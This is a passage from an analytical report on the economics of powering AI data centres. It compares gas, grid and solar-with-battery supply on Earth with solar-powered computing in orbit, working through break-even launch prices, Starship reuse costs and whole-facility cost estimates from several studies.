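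| Gas, Newkirk and colleagues | Colorado, 24,000 accelerators, diesel backup | $208 |
| Grid, Newkirk and colleagues | Houston | $55 |
| Grid, Curcio | Delivered to the site | $92 |
| Grid, Newkirk and colleagues | South-eastern California | $185 |

S&P's $61 figure leaves out backup power. According to S&P, a gas plant typically loses 2% of the year to unplanned outages and another 7% to maintenance. A data centre with no other supply would be without power for 788 hours a year. It would have power 91% of the time, far below the 99% standard Newkirk and colleagues set for solar.

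Diesel generators could fill those hours. Owning them adds about $9 per MWh of load, and supplying 9% of the energy at $300 per MWh adds about $27. After subtracting the cost of the gas saved, the total is about $94 per MWh. The generators would also run for too many hours to count as backup under typical American air-quality rules. Several smaller turbines would reduce the problem, because the operator could service them one at a time.

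Newkirk and colleagues' largest gas plant serves a site of about 655 MW, close to the size of S&P's. Its power costs $104 per MWh with gas at $3 per million British thermal units (MMBtu), the lowest price they tested. The plant has to cover peak load with some spare capacity, the site has a full set of diesel generators, and the cost includes losses on the way to the chips. Running a large data centre on gas in almost every hour therefore probably costs around $100 per MWh where fuel is cheap.

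A solar system can also use generators for its worst hours. A gas turbine that supplies a tenth of the energy adds about $30 per MWh of load, which would raise the cost of S&P's solar system to about $160. That is $66 more than gas with diesel backup, which costs $94, and almost the same gap as between S&P's original designs. Reaching 99% with panels and batteries alone makes the gap about $166. S&P suggests that a hybrid of solar, batteries and a smaller gas turbine may be the best balance.

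Plant size affects the cost of gas power much more than the cost of solar power. Small gas plants of 10 to 20 MW produce power for $250 to $300 per MWh, because small turbines cost more per kilowatt and burn more fuel for each MWh. Solar panels and batteries are modular, so their unit cost hardly changes with scale. At the Colorado site, gas and all-DC solar cost the same for a data centre of about 30 MW, and gas is cheaper for larger ones. In Houston, where the weather is cloudier, gas is cheaper for a site with 100,000 accelerators if it needs power in more than 77% of hours.

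### Turbines and fuel

Gas plants have become much more expensive. Dardour and colleagues report prices above $2,000 per kilowatt in some markets, more than double those of a few years ago, and waits of five to seven years for many turbine models. S&P's price of $2,293 is consistent with this. Newkirk and colleagues assume $1,455 to $1,600 for combined-cycle plants in 2022 dollars, or at most about $1,910 in 2028 at 3% inflation. Using S&P's price instead would add about $8 per MWh to their cost for the largest site.

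The price of fuel has a larger effect. At that site, every extra dollar per MMBtu adds about $8 to the cost of a megawatt-hour, so the cost rises from $104 with the cheapest gas to $185 with gas at $12.75. Gas would have to become roughly $8 per MMBtu more expensive, and remain so for 20 years, for S&P's gas plant to lose its $69 advantage over solar. That would make Texas gas about as expensive as California's.

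Temporary gas price spikes matter less over the life of a plant. Newkirk and colleagues used each state's prices since 2010 to simulate periods of 20 years or more, and found that volatility typically moves the lifetime cost of gas power within a range of about $11 per MWh. Past prices may understate the risk if more data centres and gas exporters compete for the same fuel. A more efficient combined-cycle plant gives a large site some protection, but is rarely worth the money for sites below about 180 MW.

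A gas site also needs some batteries to handle the fast power swings of AI training, though far fewer than a solar site. Newkirk and colleagues pass all the power from their gas plant through battery-backed equipment that smooths it. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) studies how batteries and their inverters respond to these varying loads.

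### The advantage of the grid

In Curcio's study, grid power costs $92 per MWh, less than any of the nine on-site options once the whole site's costs are included. Curcio also accounts for demand from new data centres raising the grid price, an effect most comparisons ignore.

The grid is cheaper mainly because its customers share equipment. EPRI's *Reconciling the Value of Grid Interconnection and Speed to Power* describes how pooling many kinds of power plant lowers costs and improves reliability. When one plant on the grid stops for maintenance, hundreds of others keep running. An off-grid site has to buy its own spare equipment, which sits idle most of the time. According to EPRI, nearly all data centres depend on the grid today and use on-site generators as backup.

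Most developers who plan their own power still want a grid connection. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the research firm Cleanview counted 59 planned data centres, with a combined capacity of about 90 GW, that would supply some of their own power. Occam Edge, an infrastructure risk firm, separately counted only 12 projects, totalling 10.6 GW, where on-site power is the main source.

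Newkirk and colleagues use ordinary industrial electricity prices, which exclude the cost of the new substations and power lines that a large data centre may need. Utilities usually recover that cost from all their customers. Newkirk and colleagues cite a report for Virginia's legislature, which found that data centre construction could add $37 a month to a typical household's bill. If regulators make data centres pay for these upgrades themselves, the grid's advantage over on-site power will shrink.

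### Tax credits and tariffs

S&P's figures exclude tax credits, which until recently would have closed much of the gap. The investment tax credit usually covers 30% of the purchase price of a qualifying project. For S&P's solar-and-battery system, a credit on both parts would cut the cost from $130 to about $99 per MWh.

A new project can no longer count on the whole credit. Under the July 2025 tax law, a solar plant that starts construction after 4 July 2026 has to be running by the end of 2027 to qualify. A site that breaks ground in December 2026 and takes two years to build would miss that deadline. Batteries keep the full credit if construction starts by the end of 2033, although the law restricts the use of Chinese components. With a credit on the batteries alone, S&P's solar power would cost about $118 per MWh, almost twice as much as its gas power.

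Tariffs work in the opposite direction. McKinsey names them as a main reason equipment costs more in the United States than in China. Of the $60 difference between Texas and Inner Mongolia, $42 comes from the batteries and surplus panels needed for reliability, and up to $10 from the basic solar equipment. McKinsey also attributes part of the difference to China's cheaper financing.

The latest tariff increase explains little of this. The January 2026 rise in the duty on Chinese storage batteries adds about $13 per kWh to equipment worth $75 per kWh, or only $2.50 per MWh for a site with S&P's proportions and interest rate. A complete American battery system cost three times as much as a Chinese one in 2025, so removing that increase would leave most of the difference. Other tariffs, rules that favour domestic components and the difficulty of buying from the cheapest suppliers all add to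 it.

### What $70 per MWh adds to an hour of computing

An H100 and its cooling draw 1.31 kW, so an extra $70 per MWh, or 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, adds at most 9 cents an hour. That is under 4% of a rent of $2.40 an hour. Even the $166 per MWh gap for a site that reaches 99% without generators adds only about 22 cents an hour, or 9% of the rent.

That difference could still decide whether a company makes a profit on a tight contract. After the cost of the chips and the data centre, Microsoft's agreement with IREN leaves IREN about $3 million to $5 million per megawatt over five years to pay for power, staff and interest. An extra $70 per MWh would take about $3.1 million of that. A company with such a contract has a strong reason to look for cheap power, while one that rents out chips by the hour at late-2026 prices has much more room to absorb the extra cost.

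For S&P's 627 MW data centre, solar would cost about $370 million a year more than gas. The site could power about 480,000 H100s at 1.31 kW each, and renting them out would bring in that much in around two weeks.

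## Batteries on Earth or launch to orbit: the cost of energy

A satellite in the right orbit is above the clouds and almost always in sunlight, so each of its panels produces several times as much energy as one on Earth, but everything has to be launched by rocket. For the power supply alone, orbit becomes cheaper than firm solar on Earth when the launch price falls to roughly $100 to $300 per kilogram, depending mostly on how light the panels are. In 2026, launching a full Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket, cost about $3,200 per kilogram.

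### Sunlight in a dawn-dusk orbit

Forethought estimates that a solar panel in a dawn-dusk orbit produces roughly three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth. This orbit passes close to the poles and follows the line between day and night. Earth's bulge at the equator slowly turns the plane of the orbit. At the right altitude and tilt, the plane turns once a year, so it keeps facing the sun as Earth orbits.

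Part of the advantage is brighter light. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, while manufacturers rate panels for use on Earth at 1,000. Time in the sun matters more. Forethought assumes a capacity factor of 95% in orbit and 28% for an off-grid solar site on Earth. At the same efficiency, a new panel in orbit therefore produces

$$\frac{1.361 \times 0.95}{0.28} = 4.6$$

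times as much energy. Radiation then wears the panel down. Forethought assumes that ordinary silicon cells lose 8% of their output each year in orbit, which leaves 66% after five years and brings the ratio down to about 3.

Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) give a higher figure in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, a study for Google's Project Suncatcher. They write that a panel in orbit receives up to eight times as much solar energy in a year as one at mid-latitudes. The calculation above also gives eight for a site with a capacity factor of about 16%, the world average for new solar plants in 2025. The two estimates therefore differ mainly because they assume different sites on Earth, and the lower one is more suitable for a developer who can build in a desert.

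Solar panels in orbit also need less area. Forethought's main design copies the solar array of Starlink V3, the latest satellite in SpaceX's internet network. Its array needs about 8 square metres for each kilowatt of steady power, including an allowance for five years of radiation damage. The 6 kW of panels in the example on Earth would cover about 29 square metres at an efficiency of 21%.

A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit at an altitude of about 600 km still passes through Earth's shadow for up to 20 minutes on each orbit during about three months of the year. To maintain a steady kilowatt through 20 minutes of shadow, a battery must supply a third of a kilowatt-hour, about a fiftieth of the 17 kWh needed on Earth. However, the battery's weight matters in orbit. A battery that stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram weighs 3.3 kg for each kilowatt if the operator uses only half its capacity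 to make it last.

### The break-even launch price

The power supply on Earth costs $8,125 for each steady kilowatt and lasts 20 years. A satellite lasts about five years, so its owner has to buy four in the same period, and comparing purchase prices directly would make the supply on Earth look too expensive. At 7% interest, $8,125 repaid over 20 years comes to $767 a year. The same yearly payment over five years would repay $3,145, so a kilowatt of power in orbit can cost at most that much without being more expensive than on Earth.

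The money has to cover both the hardware and its launch. The break-even launch price L, in dollars per kilogram, is

$$L = \frac{E \times \dfrac{CRF_{20}}{CRF_{5}} - H}{m}$$

where E is the purchase price of the supply on Earth, H is the price of the space hardware and m is its mass, all per steady kilowatt. If the hardware weighed 10 kg per kilowatt and cost nothing, the break-even would be $314 per kilogram.

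Ten kilograms per kilowatt is close to what SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, has suggested for a complete satellite. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) uses Musk's figure of 10,000 tonnes per gigawatt and an expected launch price of $200 per kilogram, which gives $2 billion per gigawatt, or $2,000 per kilowatt. That is about a quarter of the $8,125 for firm solar, but over their different lifetimes the launch costs $488 a year and the solar supply $767. The launch price doesn't include the satellite.

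Published designs for the power supply vary in mass by more than a factor of three.

| Design | What the mass includes | Kilograms per kW | Hardware price per kW | Break-even launch price per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | – | 10 | Not counted | $314 |
| Forethought, lightweight array | Panels and structure | 8.43 | $752 | $284 |
| Forethought, Starlink V3 type | Panels and structure | 17.56 | $1,198 | $111 |
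| Turyshev | Panels, batteries and radiators | 29.4 | Not counted | $107 |

The Starlink V3 type is the safer guide because Forethought derives its mass from the specifications of a real satellite, whereas the lightweight array's mass is calculated from the masses of its components. Adding 3.3 kg of batteries would lower the break-even from $111 to $93 for the Starlink type and from $284 to $204 for the lightweight one, even if the batteries were free. Turyshev's figure already includes batteries, but it also includes the radiators that remove the computers' heat, so it overstates the mass of the power supply alone.

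SpaceX says its design will be much lighter. TechSpot (2026) reports that the company's planned AI1 satellite would provide 120 kW of sustained computing power and 150 kW at peak, or roughly 70 kW per ton. That is about 14 kg per kilowatt for the whole satellite, including the computers and radiators. A Starlink V3 array with no allowance for ageing would weigh 11.6 kg per kilowatt, leaving less than 3 kg for everything else. SpaceX would therefore need lighter panels, or the 70 kW per ton may refer to peak power, in which case the satellite would weigh about 18 kg per sustained kilowatt.

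### Cheaper batteries make little difference

Cheaper batteries on Earth have a small effect on the launch price at which orbit breaks even. Each $10 per kWh off the price of batteries saves $170 on the 17 kWh battery, or about $66 when converted to the satellite's five-year life. At 10 kg per kilowatt, that lowers the break-even launch price by about $6.60 per kilogram. Free batteries would lower it by about $82 per kilogram, from $314 to $232.

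The effect is small because panels make up $6,000 of the $8,125. If batteries were free, the owner could buy more storage and fewer panels, which would lower the break-even further. The saving would be limited, though, because the site would still need about 5 kW of panels to get through an average day.

The next table tests other assumptions, using Forethought's two arrays with their hardware prices included.

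| Change | Break-even per kg, Starlink V3 type | Break-even per kg, lightweight array |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $111 | $284 |
| Batteries on Earth $10 per kWh cheaper | $107 | $276 |
| Free batteries on Earth | $64 | $186 |
| World average prices for panels and batteries in 2025 | $72 | $204 |
| American prices for panels and batteries | $194 | $457 |
| 9 kW of panels and 21 kWh of batteries on Earth | $188 | $445 |
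| Space hardware at twice the price | $43 | $195 |
| Satellite lasting 10 years instead of 5 | $134 | $332 |

For the Starlink-type array, doubling the price of the space hardware would weaken the case for orbit more than making batteries on Earth free. Forethought assumes this hardware costs $0.75 per watt. Above about $2 per watt, the hardware alone would use up the whole $3,145, and orbit would cost more than Earth even if launch were free.

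This rules out the solar cells that most long-lived spacecraft use. Those cells resist radiation very well, losing only about 0.18% of their power a year on one Chinese satellite. But Forethought puts their price at $50 to $100 per watt, so the cells for one steady kilowatt would cost more than $50,000. The economic case for orbit therefore depends on silicon cells, which cost $0.20 to $0.50 per watt. Starlink satellites already use them, and because they resemble the cells in panels on Earth, a fall in cell prices would lower costs both in orbit and on the ground.

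Panel degradation would offset much of the benefit of a longer satellite life. Over ten years, the owner could spend $5,387 on each kilowatt instead of $3,145. But if silicon panels kept losing 8% of their output a year, only 43% of the original output would remain, so the satellite would need an array about 50% larger. If the panels stopped degrading after five years, the Starlink type's break-even would rise to about $239. The computers would also be ten years old by then, so an owner may prefer to replace the satellite sooner.

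Higher interest rates favour orbit, because the owner on Earth pays for 20 years of power in advance. At 10%, the Starlink type's break-even rises from $111 to $138. Adding maintenance and a replacement battery after 13 years to the cost on Earth has almost the same effect, raising the break-even to $135.

### The $250 and $50 thresholds

Forethought's own threshold for competing with off-grid solar is higher, at about $250 per kilogram for the same Starlink-type array. The site on Earth has 3.5 kW of panels and 12 kWh of batteries for each kilowatt of load, uses a gas turbine 10% of the time, and costs $5,590 per kilowatt. Subtracting $1,198 for the array in orbit and dividing by 17.56 kg gives $250 per kilogram.

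This calculation doesn't adjust for how long each supply lasts. In effect, it assumes that the owner on Earth discards the panels, batteries and turbine after five years, along with the computers. Forethought does spread the cost of buildings and power over 20 years when it compares whole data centres. If the panels, batteries and turbine last 20 years, and the $153 that Forethought allows for fuel and maintenance covers five years, the threshold falls to about $60.

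Forethought's comparison favours Earth by assuming that a gas turbine costs $562 per kilowatt, while Newkirk and colleagues assume $1,510. Using the higher price would raise the threshold from $60 to about $80. Forethought also ignores the slower ageing of panels on Earth. Neither correction brings the threshold close to $250, so launch prices have to fall well below $250 before orbit beats a solar site with gas backup.

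Forethought also considers a site that uses no gas and aims for more than 99.9% uptime. Each kilowatt needs 4.6 kW of panels and 80 kWh of batteries and costs $20,307, 69% of it for batteries. By Forethought's method, the Starlink-type array would become cheaper than this site once the launch price fell to about $1,090 per kilogram. If batteries cost $50 per kWh instead of $175, the threshold would still be $519 per kilogram. Forethought concludes that orbit's advantage does not depend on expensive batteries.

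Over a 20-year life, those two thresholds fall to about $380 and $160. Battery prices matter much more for this site than for the one with 17 kWh, because a $10 per kWh change in price moves the threshold by about $18 here and $4 there. But an owner who wanted 99.9% uptime would usually buy a generator instead of so many batteries, and Forethought recommends reliable backup as the default.

Forethought's lower threshold, about $50 per kilogram, comes from a different comparison. At that launch price, it estimates that solar power in orbit would cost $25 to $45 per MWh, less than power from any source on Earth today. Its figures for Earth are typical costs at the power plant and exclude the batteries or backup that a data centre needs.

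Forethought divides the $5,590 for its solar and gas site by the 43.8 MWh that a steady kilowatt uses in five years, which gives $128 per MWh without interest. At 7% interest and a $50 launch price, power in orbit would cost about $33 per MWh with the lightweight array and $58 with the Starlink type, not counting the arrays' surplus power in their early years. Only the lightweight array would clearly beat the cheapest sources on Earth.

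The same method gives a break-even launch price against any source of power on Earth. For the Starlink type, each $10 per MWh added to the cost of energy on Earth raises that launch price by about $20 per kilogram.

| Power on Earth | Cost per MWh | Break-even launch price per kg |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, Houston | $55 | $44 |
| Large gas plant with backup, cheap fuel | About $100 | $136 |
| Solar and batteries for 99% of hours, West Texas | $270 | $484 |

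Cheaper energy would therefore give an owner with access to Houston's grid a reason to go to orbit only if the launch price were below $50. An owner who insisted on only solar power and batteries in West Texas could justify a launch price nearly ten times as high.

### Google's $200 threshold

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues derive a threshold of about $200 per kilogram by comparing launch costs with a data centre's power bill. They use a Starlink v2 mini satellite, which weighs 575 kg and has panels that they estimate can produce 28 kW. At $200 per kilogram, launching it costs about $4,100 per kilowatt, or roughly $810 a year over a five-year life. American data centres spend $570 to $3,000 a year on power per kilowatt of computing, depending on local prices and cooling efficiency.

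At the $3,600 per kilogram that the study uses for Falcon 9, the same launch would cost $14,700 a year. The researchers describe the two costs as roughly comparable because of the fall to $810. They say they have not done a full economic analysis, and the $810 leaves out interest and the cost of building the satellite. Interest at 7% would raise the cost of launch alone to about $1,000 a year.

Firm solar on Earth, at $767 a year, is near the bottom of the study's range for data centre power. At $200 per kilogram, launching a Starlink v2 mini would cost more than firm solar on Earth, even before paying for the satellite. However, the satellite's 575 kg includes communications equipment that is not part of a power supply.

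| Threshold per kg | What the owner pays for in orbit | What it replaces on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| $50, Forethought | Array and launch | The cheapest power plants, without storage |
| $111, worked example | Array and launch | Solar and batteries with a 20-year life |
| $200, Google | Launch of a complete Starlink satellite, but not its construction | An American data centre's power bill |
| $250, Forethought | Array and launch | Solar, batteries and gas, written off over five years |

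The $200 and $250 thresholds are similar, but they leave out different costs and so don't independently confirm each other. Google's threshold excludes the cost of the hardware in orbit, and Forethought's assumes too short a life for the hardware on Earth. Correcting either one lowers the launch price at which orbit becomes competitive.

### Launch prices in 2026

SpaceX sells a dedicated Falcon 9 launch for about $74 million, according to the space industry website New Space Economy. With a full load of 22,800 kg, that is $3,246 per kilogram. A customer with a small satellite can share a rocket for $7,000 per kilogram, with a minimum charge of $350,000. The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* gives a slightly lower Falcon 9 price of $2,700 to $3,000 per kilogram.

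Forethought put the going rate for launch at about $1,500 per kilogram in May 2026. This is probably the price per kilogram on a full Falcon Heavy, SpaceX's larger rocket, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put at about $1,800. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering, gives the Falcon Heavy a capacity of about 64 tonnes to low orbit. At $1,500 per kilogram, a full one would cost $96 million.

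At these prices, orbit is far from competitive. Launching 17.56 kg costs about $26,000 at $1,500 per kilogram, about as much as the computers themselves, and $57,000 on a Falcon 9, more than twice as much. This is one reason SemiAnalysis finds that computing in orbit with today's technology costs several times more than on Earth. Turyshev allows $250 to $1,000 per kilogram for both building and launching the satellite, and calculates that Falcon 9's launch price alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that.

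Experience with reusable rockets has not made Falcon 9 cheaper for customers either. SpaceX quoted about $54 million for a launch in 2011, before it reused any boosters, and raised the price to $62 million, $67 million and then $74 million as reuse became routine. Inflation explains part of the increase, but SpaceX also had little competition and plenty of demand. If SpaceX's own costs fall, customers may wait a long time to benefit.

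### Starship's record

All the low launch prices in these studies depend on Starship, a much larger SpaceX rocket designed to be fully reusable. Its booster, Super Heavy, lifts it off the ground, and its upper stage, usually called the ship, carries the satellites into orbit. Mechanical arms on the launch tower are supposed to catch both when they return.

Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its 14th test flight. It released 26 Starlink V3 satellites, the first working satellites it had put into orbit (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*). An engine on the ship shut down early, and SpaceX ended the flight after nearly two orbits.

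The 15th flight, on 13 and 14 November, lasted 22.5 hours and released another 26 satellites. SpaceX then caught the ship at the launch site, its first recovery of a ship from orbit, according to Boyle's *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time* (2026). Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test, booster fails to return* (2026) describes the flight as the first planned attempt to catch both the ship and the booster, but the booster came down in the Gulf of Mexico after a fuel-system alarm.

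SpaceX has caught boosters on earlier flights and a ship on this one, but never both from the same launch. It has reflown a booster, but reflying a ship without expensive repairs is a harder test because the ship's underside reaches more than 1,400°C as it returns from orbit. Musk has called a reusable heat shield the "biggest remaining problem" for Starship. Engineers can now examine a ship after a full re-entry, which should give a first indication of how much work each one needs between flights.

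### Cost against the number of flights

Forethought estimates how Starship's cost falls as each vehicle flies more often. It assumes a booster costs $60 million to build and a ship $30 million, and that each flight adds $2 million to $5 million for operations and repairs. The last column shows the result recalculated for 100 tonnes, the payload SpaceX designed the current version, V3, to carry with full reuse.

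| Flights per booster | Flights per ship | Cost per flight | Forethought's payload | Cost per kg | Cost per kg at 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $95 million | 200 tonnes | $475 | $950 |
| 10 | 1 | $41 million | 180 tonnes | $228 | $410 |
| 10 | 10 | $14 million | 150 tonnes | $93 | $140 |
| 25 | 25 | $7.6 million | 150 tonnes | $51 | $76 |
| 50 | 50 | $4.8 million | 150 tonnes | $32 | $48 |
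| 100 | 100 | $2.9 million | 150 tonnes | $19 | $29 |

Most of the saving from reuse comes from the first ten or so flights. Flying each vehicle ten times instead of once saves $81 million per launch, and flying it 100 times saves only $11 million more. To reach the break-even price of $111 per kilogram with 100 tonnes of payload, a launch can cost at most $11.1 million. If operations and repairs cost $4.5 million per launch, each booster and ship has to fly about 14 times. Falcon 9 boosters typically fly about 15 times, and the record was 33 when Forethought wrote. But a Falcon booster never reaches orbital speed, so it heats up much less than a ship returning from orbit.

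Reusing only the booster is not enough for the Starlink-type array, even with Forethought's larger payload. Tim Farrar, a satellite market analyst, is more pessimistic. *Starship's path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX's S-1* (2026) quotes his estimate that a Starship launch without full reuse could cost as much as $100 million, or $1,000 per kilogram. This is close to the $950 in the table for a vehicle that flies once with a 100-tonne payload.

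Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a similar estimate for a future version of Starship that carries 200 tonnes. Launch would cost about $460 per kilogram with no reuse, $60 or less with ten uses of each component, and $15 or less with 100. For the last figure, they assume that repairs between flights cost about 1% of the vehicle's price, as they estimate for Falcon 9. If repairs cost 15%, launch would cost $38 per kilogram. The cost can't fall below about $8 per kilogram, which is the cost of fuel.

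These are all costs to SpaceX, which has not published a standard price for cargo on Starship. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider profit margins of up to 75%, the highest estimate of SpaceX's current margin. At that margin, a customer would pay four times SpaceX's cost, so a cost of $93 per kilogram would mean a price of about $370. SpaceX's cost would have to fall to about $28 per kilogram before an outside customer paid $111 or less. By Forethought's figures, that would take 50 to 100 flights per vehicle. SpaceX can launch its own AI satellites at cost, so orbit could make sense for SpaceX years before it does for Google.

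Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also project launch prices from SpaceX's record. Its price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass it has launched. If that trend continues from Falcon Heavy's $1,800 per kilogram, the price would reach $200 after SpaceX launches another 370,000 tonnes. That would take about 1,800 Starship launches of 200 tonnes each, or 180 a year over the decade to 2035. If SpaceX launched only 104,000 tonnes, the price would fall to about $300.

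SpaceX put 2,213 tonnes into orbit in 2025, so it would have to average about 17 times that each year. When Forethought wrote, American regulators allowed at most 145 Starship launches a year from approved sites. The projection also relies on a trend across several rockets, and the researchers note that its result is very sensitive to the starting point. Starship could beat the trend or fall behind it, depending on how easy its ships are to reuse.

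SpaceX plans to start making AI satellites in large numbers as soon as late 2027. For launch to be cheap enough by then, SpaceX would have to go from catching its first ship to flying each ship a dozen times or more within about a year. Launching satellites from the first production runs is therefore likely to cost more than it saves on energy.

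## The whole cost of a data centre in orbit

A kilowatt of AI computers running on firm solar costs $7,011 a year, of which power is only $767, so free electricity would make computing on Earth about 11% cheaper. An owner in orbit has no power bill, but has to launch the computers, the solar panels, radiators for cooling and a spacecraft to carry everything, and replace it all about every five years.

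*To Boldly Go*, a study for SemiAnalysis by Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026), compares the cost of a 30.5 kW satellite carrying 16 Nvidia B300 accelerators with that of the same computers on Earth, at 2026 prices.

| Cost per accelerator-hour | Orbit | Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | $2.00 | $1.81 |
| Spacecraft and launch, or building and power equipment | $6.29 | $0.36 |
| Running costs, including electricity on Earth | $0.36 | $0.21 |
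| Total, with rounding | $8.64 | $2.37 |
| Total after allowing for faults and spare chips | $10.91 | $2.49 |

The computers cost almost the same to buy in both places. Their hourly cost is higher in orbit mainly because Nishball and colleagues assume that investors would want a 15% return on such a risky project, compared with 10.3% on Earth. The large difference is in the second row. The spacecraft and its launch cost $3.1 million and last five years, while the equivalent facilities on Earth cost $382,000 and last 15.

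### What has to be launched

Turyshev estimates the mass of a satellite for each kilowatt of computing, using an example that delivers 1 MW.

| Part of the satellite | Kilograms per kW of computing |
|---|---|
| Solar panels | 16.9 |
| Radiators | 12.5 |
| Batteries | 0 |
| Structure, propulsion, communications, shielding and computer packaging | 5 to 30 |
| Total | 34 to 59 |

The first three rows add up to the 29.4 kg used earlier for the power supply. The battery row is zero because the example assumes an orbit that never enters Earth's shadow. Batteries to cover 20-minute eclipses would add about 4 kg.

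Other studies imply similar masses. Nishball and colleagues give a price of $1,400 to $1,800 per kilogram for a Falcon 9 launch, so their $1.6 million launch bill would cover 29 to 37 kg per kilowatt. In one of Forethought's scenarios, 1,095 Starship launches carry about 4 GW of computing, which is 41 kg per kilowatt if each rocket carries 150 tonnes.

Turyshev then sets two conditions that a data centre in orbit has to meet to compete for customers on Earth:

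$$(L + B)\,m + C_{\text{link}} + C_{\text{ops}} \le C_{\text{Earth}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Gamma \le \Gamma_{\max}$$

L is the launch price per kilogram, B is the cost of building a kilogram of spacecraft, and m is the mass per kilowatt of computing. C_link is the cost of communicating with the ground, and C_ops is the cost of operating the satellites. The total cost in orbit must not exceed C_Earth, the cost of the building, cooling and electrical equipment on Earth. Both sides leave out the chips, which the owner must buy either way. In the second condition, Γ is the data that the work exchanges with the ground per unit of energy, and it must not exceed what the links can carry.

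Turyshev puts C_Earth at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. For a satellite that weighs 40 kg per kilowatt, that leaves $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch it. Each $1,000 per kilowatt spent on links or operations lowers that allowance by $25 per kilogram.

Building a satellite can use up the whole allowance before launch. Excluding computers and launch, the spacecraft in Nishball and colleagues' example costs about $1.5 million, or roughly $1,300 to $1,700 per kilogram. Mass production should greatly reduce this. Forethought's Starlink-type solar array costs only $68 per kilogram, though an array is much simpler than a complete spacecraft.

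The allowance also leaves out the satellite's shorter life and the electricity a site on Earth must buy. At 7% interest, a $20,000 facility costs $1,888 a year over 20 years, and electricity at $100 per MWh adds $876. The same yearly payments over the satellite's five-year life would repay $11,330, or $283 per kilogram instead of $500. The full range narrows from $250–$1,000 to about $190–$480 per kilogram.

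### Forethought's six scenarios

Forethought calculates the five-year cost of 1 GW of computing for three versions of a data centre on Earth and three in orbit. All six totals include $25.6 billion for computers, and the last column shows each total without that amount.

| Scenario | Total, billions | Without computers, billions |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, grid | $37.6 | $12.0 |
| Earth, solar with gas backup | $36.8 | $11.2 |
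| Earth, off-grid with full battery backup | $42.5 | $16.9 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 | $22.6 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 | $9.4 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 | $4.7 |

Forethought concludes that orbit could match Earth on cost at a launch price of around $100 per kilogram. But its $100 scenario also assumes servers 17% lighter than those on Earth, and its $50 scenario assumes servers 54% lighter. Both use thinner, warmer radiators than the $250 scenario.

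Separating the two effects requires an estimate of each satellite's mass. Forethought's radiator figures imply roughly 44 kg per kilowatt in the $250 scenario and 35 kg in the $100 one. Including the 38% that Forethought adds for failed chips, each $10 increase in the launch price adds about $0.6 billion to the cost of the heavier design and $0.5 billion to that of the lighter one. The table shows the launch price at which each design would cost as much as each site on Earth, with other costs unchanged.

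| Satellite | Against solar with gas | Against the grid | Against full battery backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier design, 44 kg per kW | $60 per kg | $75 | $155 |
| Lighter design, 35 kg per kW | $135 per kg | $155 | $255 |

A launch price of $100 per kilogram is a reasonable middle value for comparison with the cheapest site on Earth, but making the satellite lighter matters as much as lowering the launch price.

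Forethought treats running costs in orbit as close to zero, apart from replacement satellites. Nishball and colleagues include ground control and communications, and expect their cost to fall to about 15 cents per accelerator-hour by the mid-2030s, or $3.4 billion per gigawatt over five years. Adding this to the $100 scenario raises the total from $35.0 billion to $38.4 billion, which is more than the total for either the grid or solar with gas.

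Including interest could make orbit compare better with Earth on cost. Forethought spreads the cost of buildings and power equipment on Earth over 20 years, so a quarter of their price counts towards a five-year total. If that leaves out interest, as Forethought's energy calculation does, charging 7% would raise the share to 39%. The five-year total for Earth would then rise by $1.4 billion for every $10 billion of buildings and power equipment.

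### McCalip's much higher total

Andrew McCalip, head of research and development at the space manufacturing company Varda Space Industries, maintains a public cost model that is far less favourable to orbit. On 20 July 2026, it put the five-year cost of 1 GW at $51.1 billion in orbit and $15.9 billion on Earth, according to TechTarget's *When orbital AI data centers become business reality*.

McCalip's total of $15.9 billion for Earth is less than the $25.6 billion Forethought allows for the computers alone, so McCalip's totals must leave the computers out. Adding them brings the totals to $76.7 billion for orbit and $41.5 billion for Earth, so orbit costs 1.8 times as much as Earth instead of 3.2 times.

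McCalip and Forethought largely agree about costs on Earth, where Forethought's three sites cost $11.2 billion to $16.9 billion without computers. They disagree about orbit, where McCalip's total is $51.1 billion and Forethought's figures are $4.7 billion to $22.6 billion. TechTarget attributes McCalip's high total mostly to launch and hardware. At 40 kg per kilowatt, that total is about $1,280 per kilogram of satellite, compared with $565 in Forethought's most expensive orbital scenario. The most likely explanation is that McCalip's prices are closer to today's, while Forethought assumes that Starship succeeds.

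| Estimate | Orbit | Earth | Orbit ÷ Earth | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, $100 per kg | $35.0 billion | $36.8 billion | 0.95 | Ground control, and computing lost to radiation |
| McCalip, July 2026 | $51.1 billion | $15.9 billion | 3.2 | Computers |
| Nishball and colleagues, 2026 | $10.91 an hour | $2.49 an hour | 4.4 | Savings from large-scale production |

Nishball and colleagues expect a data centre in orbit to cost around 30% more than one on Earth by the early 2030s, and about the same by around 2040. They assume that launch, radiators and solar arrays will become much cheaper. They expect costs to be nearly equal in the early 2030s only if building on Earth also becomes much harder and more expensive.

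McKinsey's analysis of the plans of Starcloud, an American start-up, is more optimistic. According to TechTarget, McKinsey concluded that orbit becomes cheaper once launch costs less than $500 per kilogram. Forethought examined Starcloud's published costs and found them too optimistic.

### Getting rid of the heat

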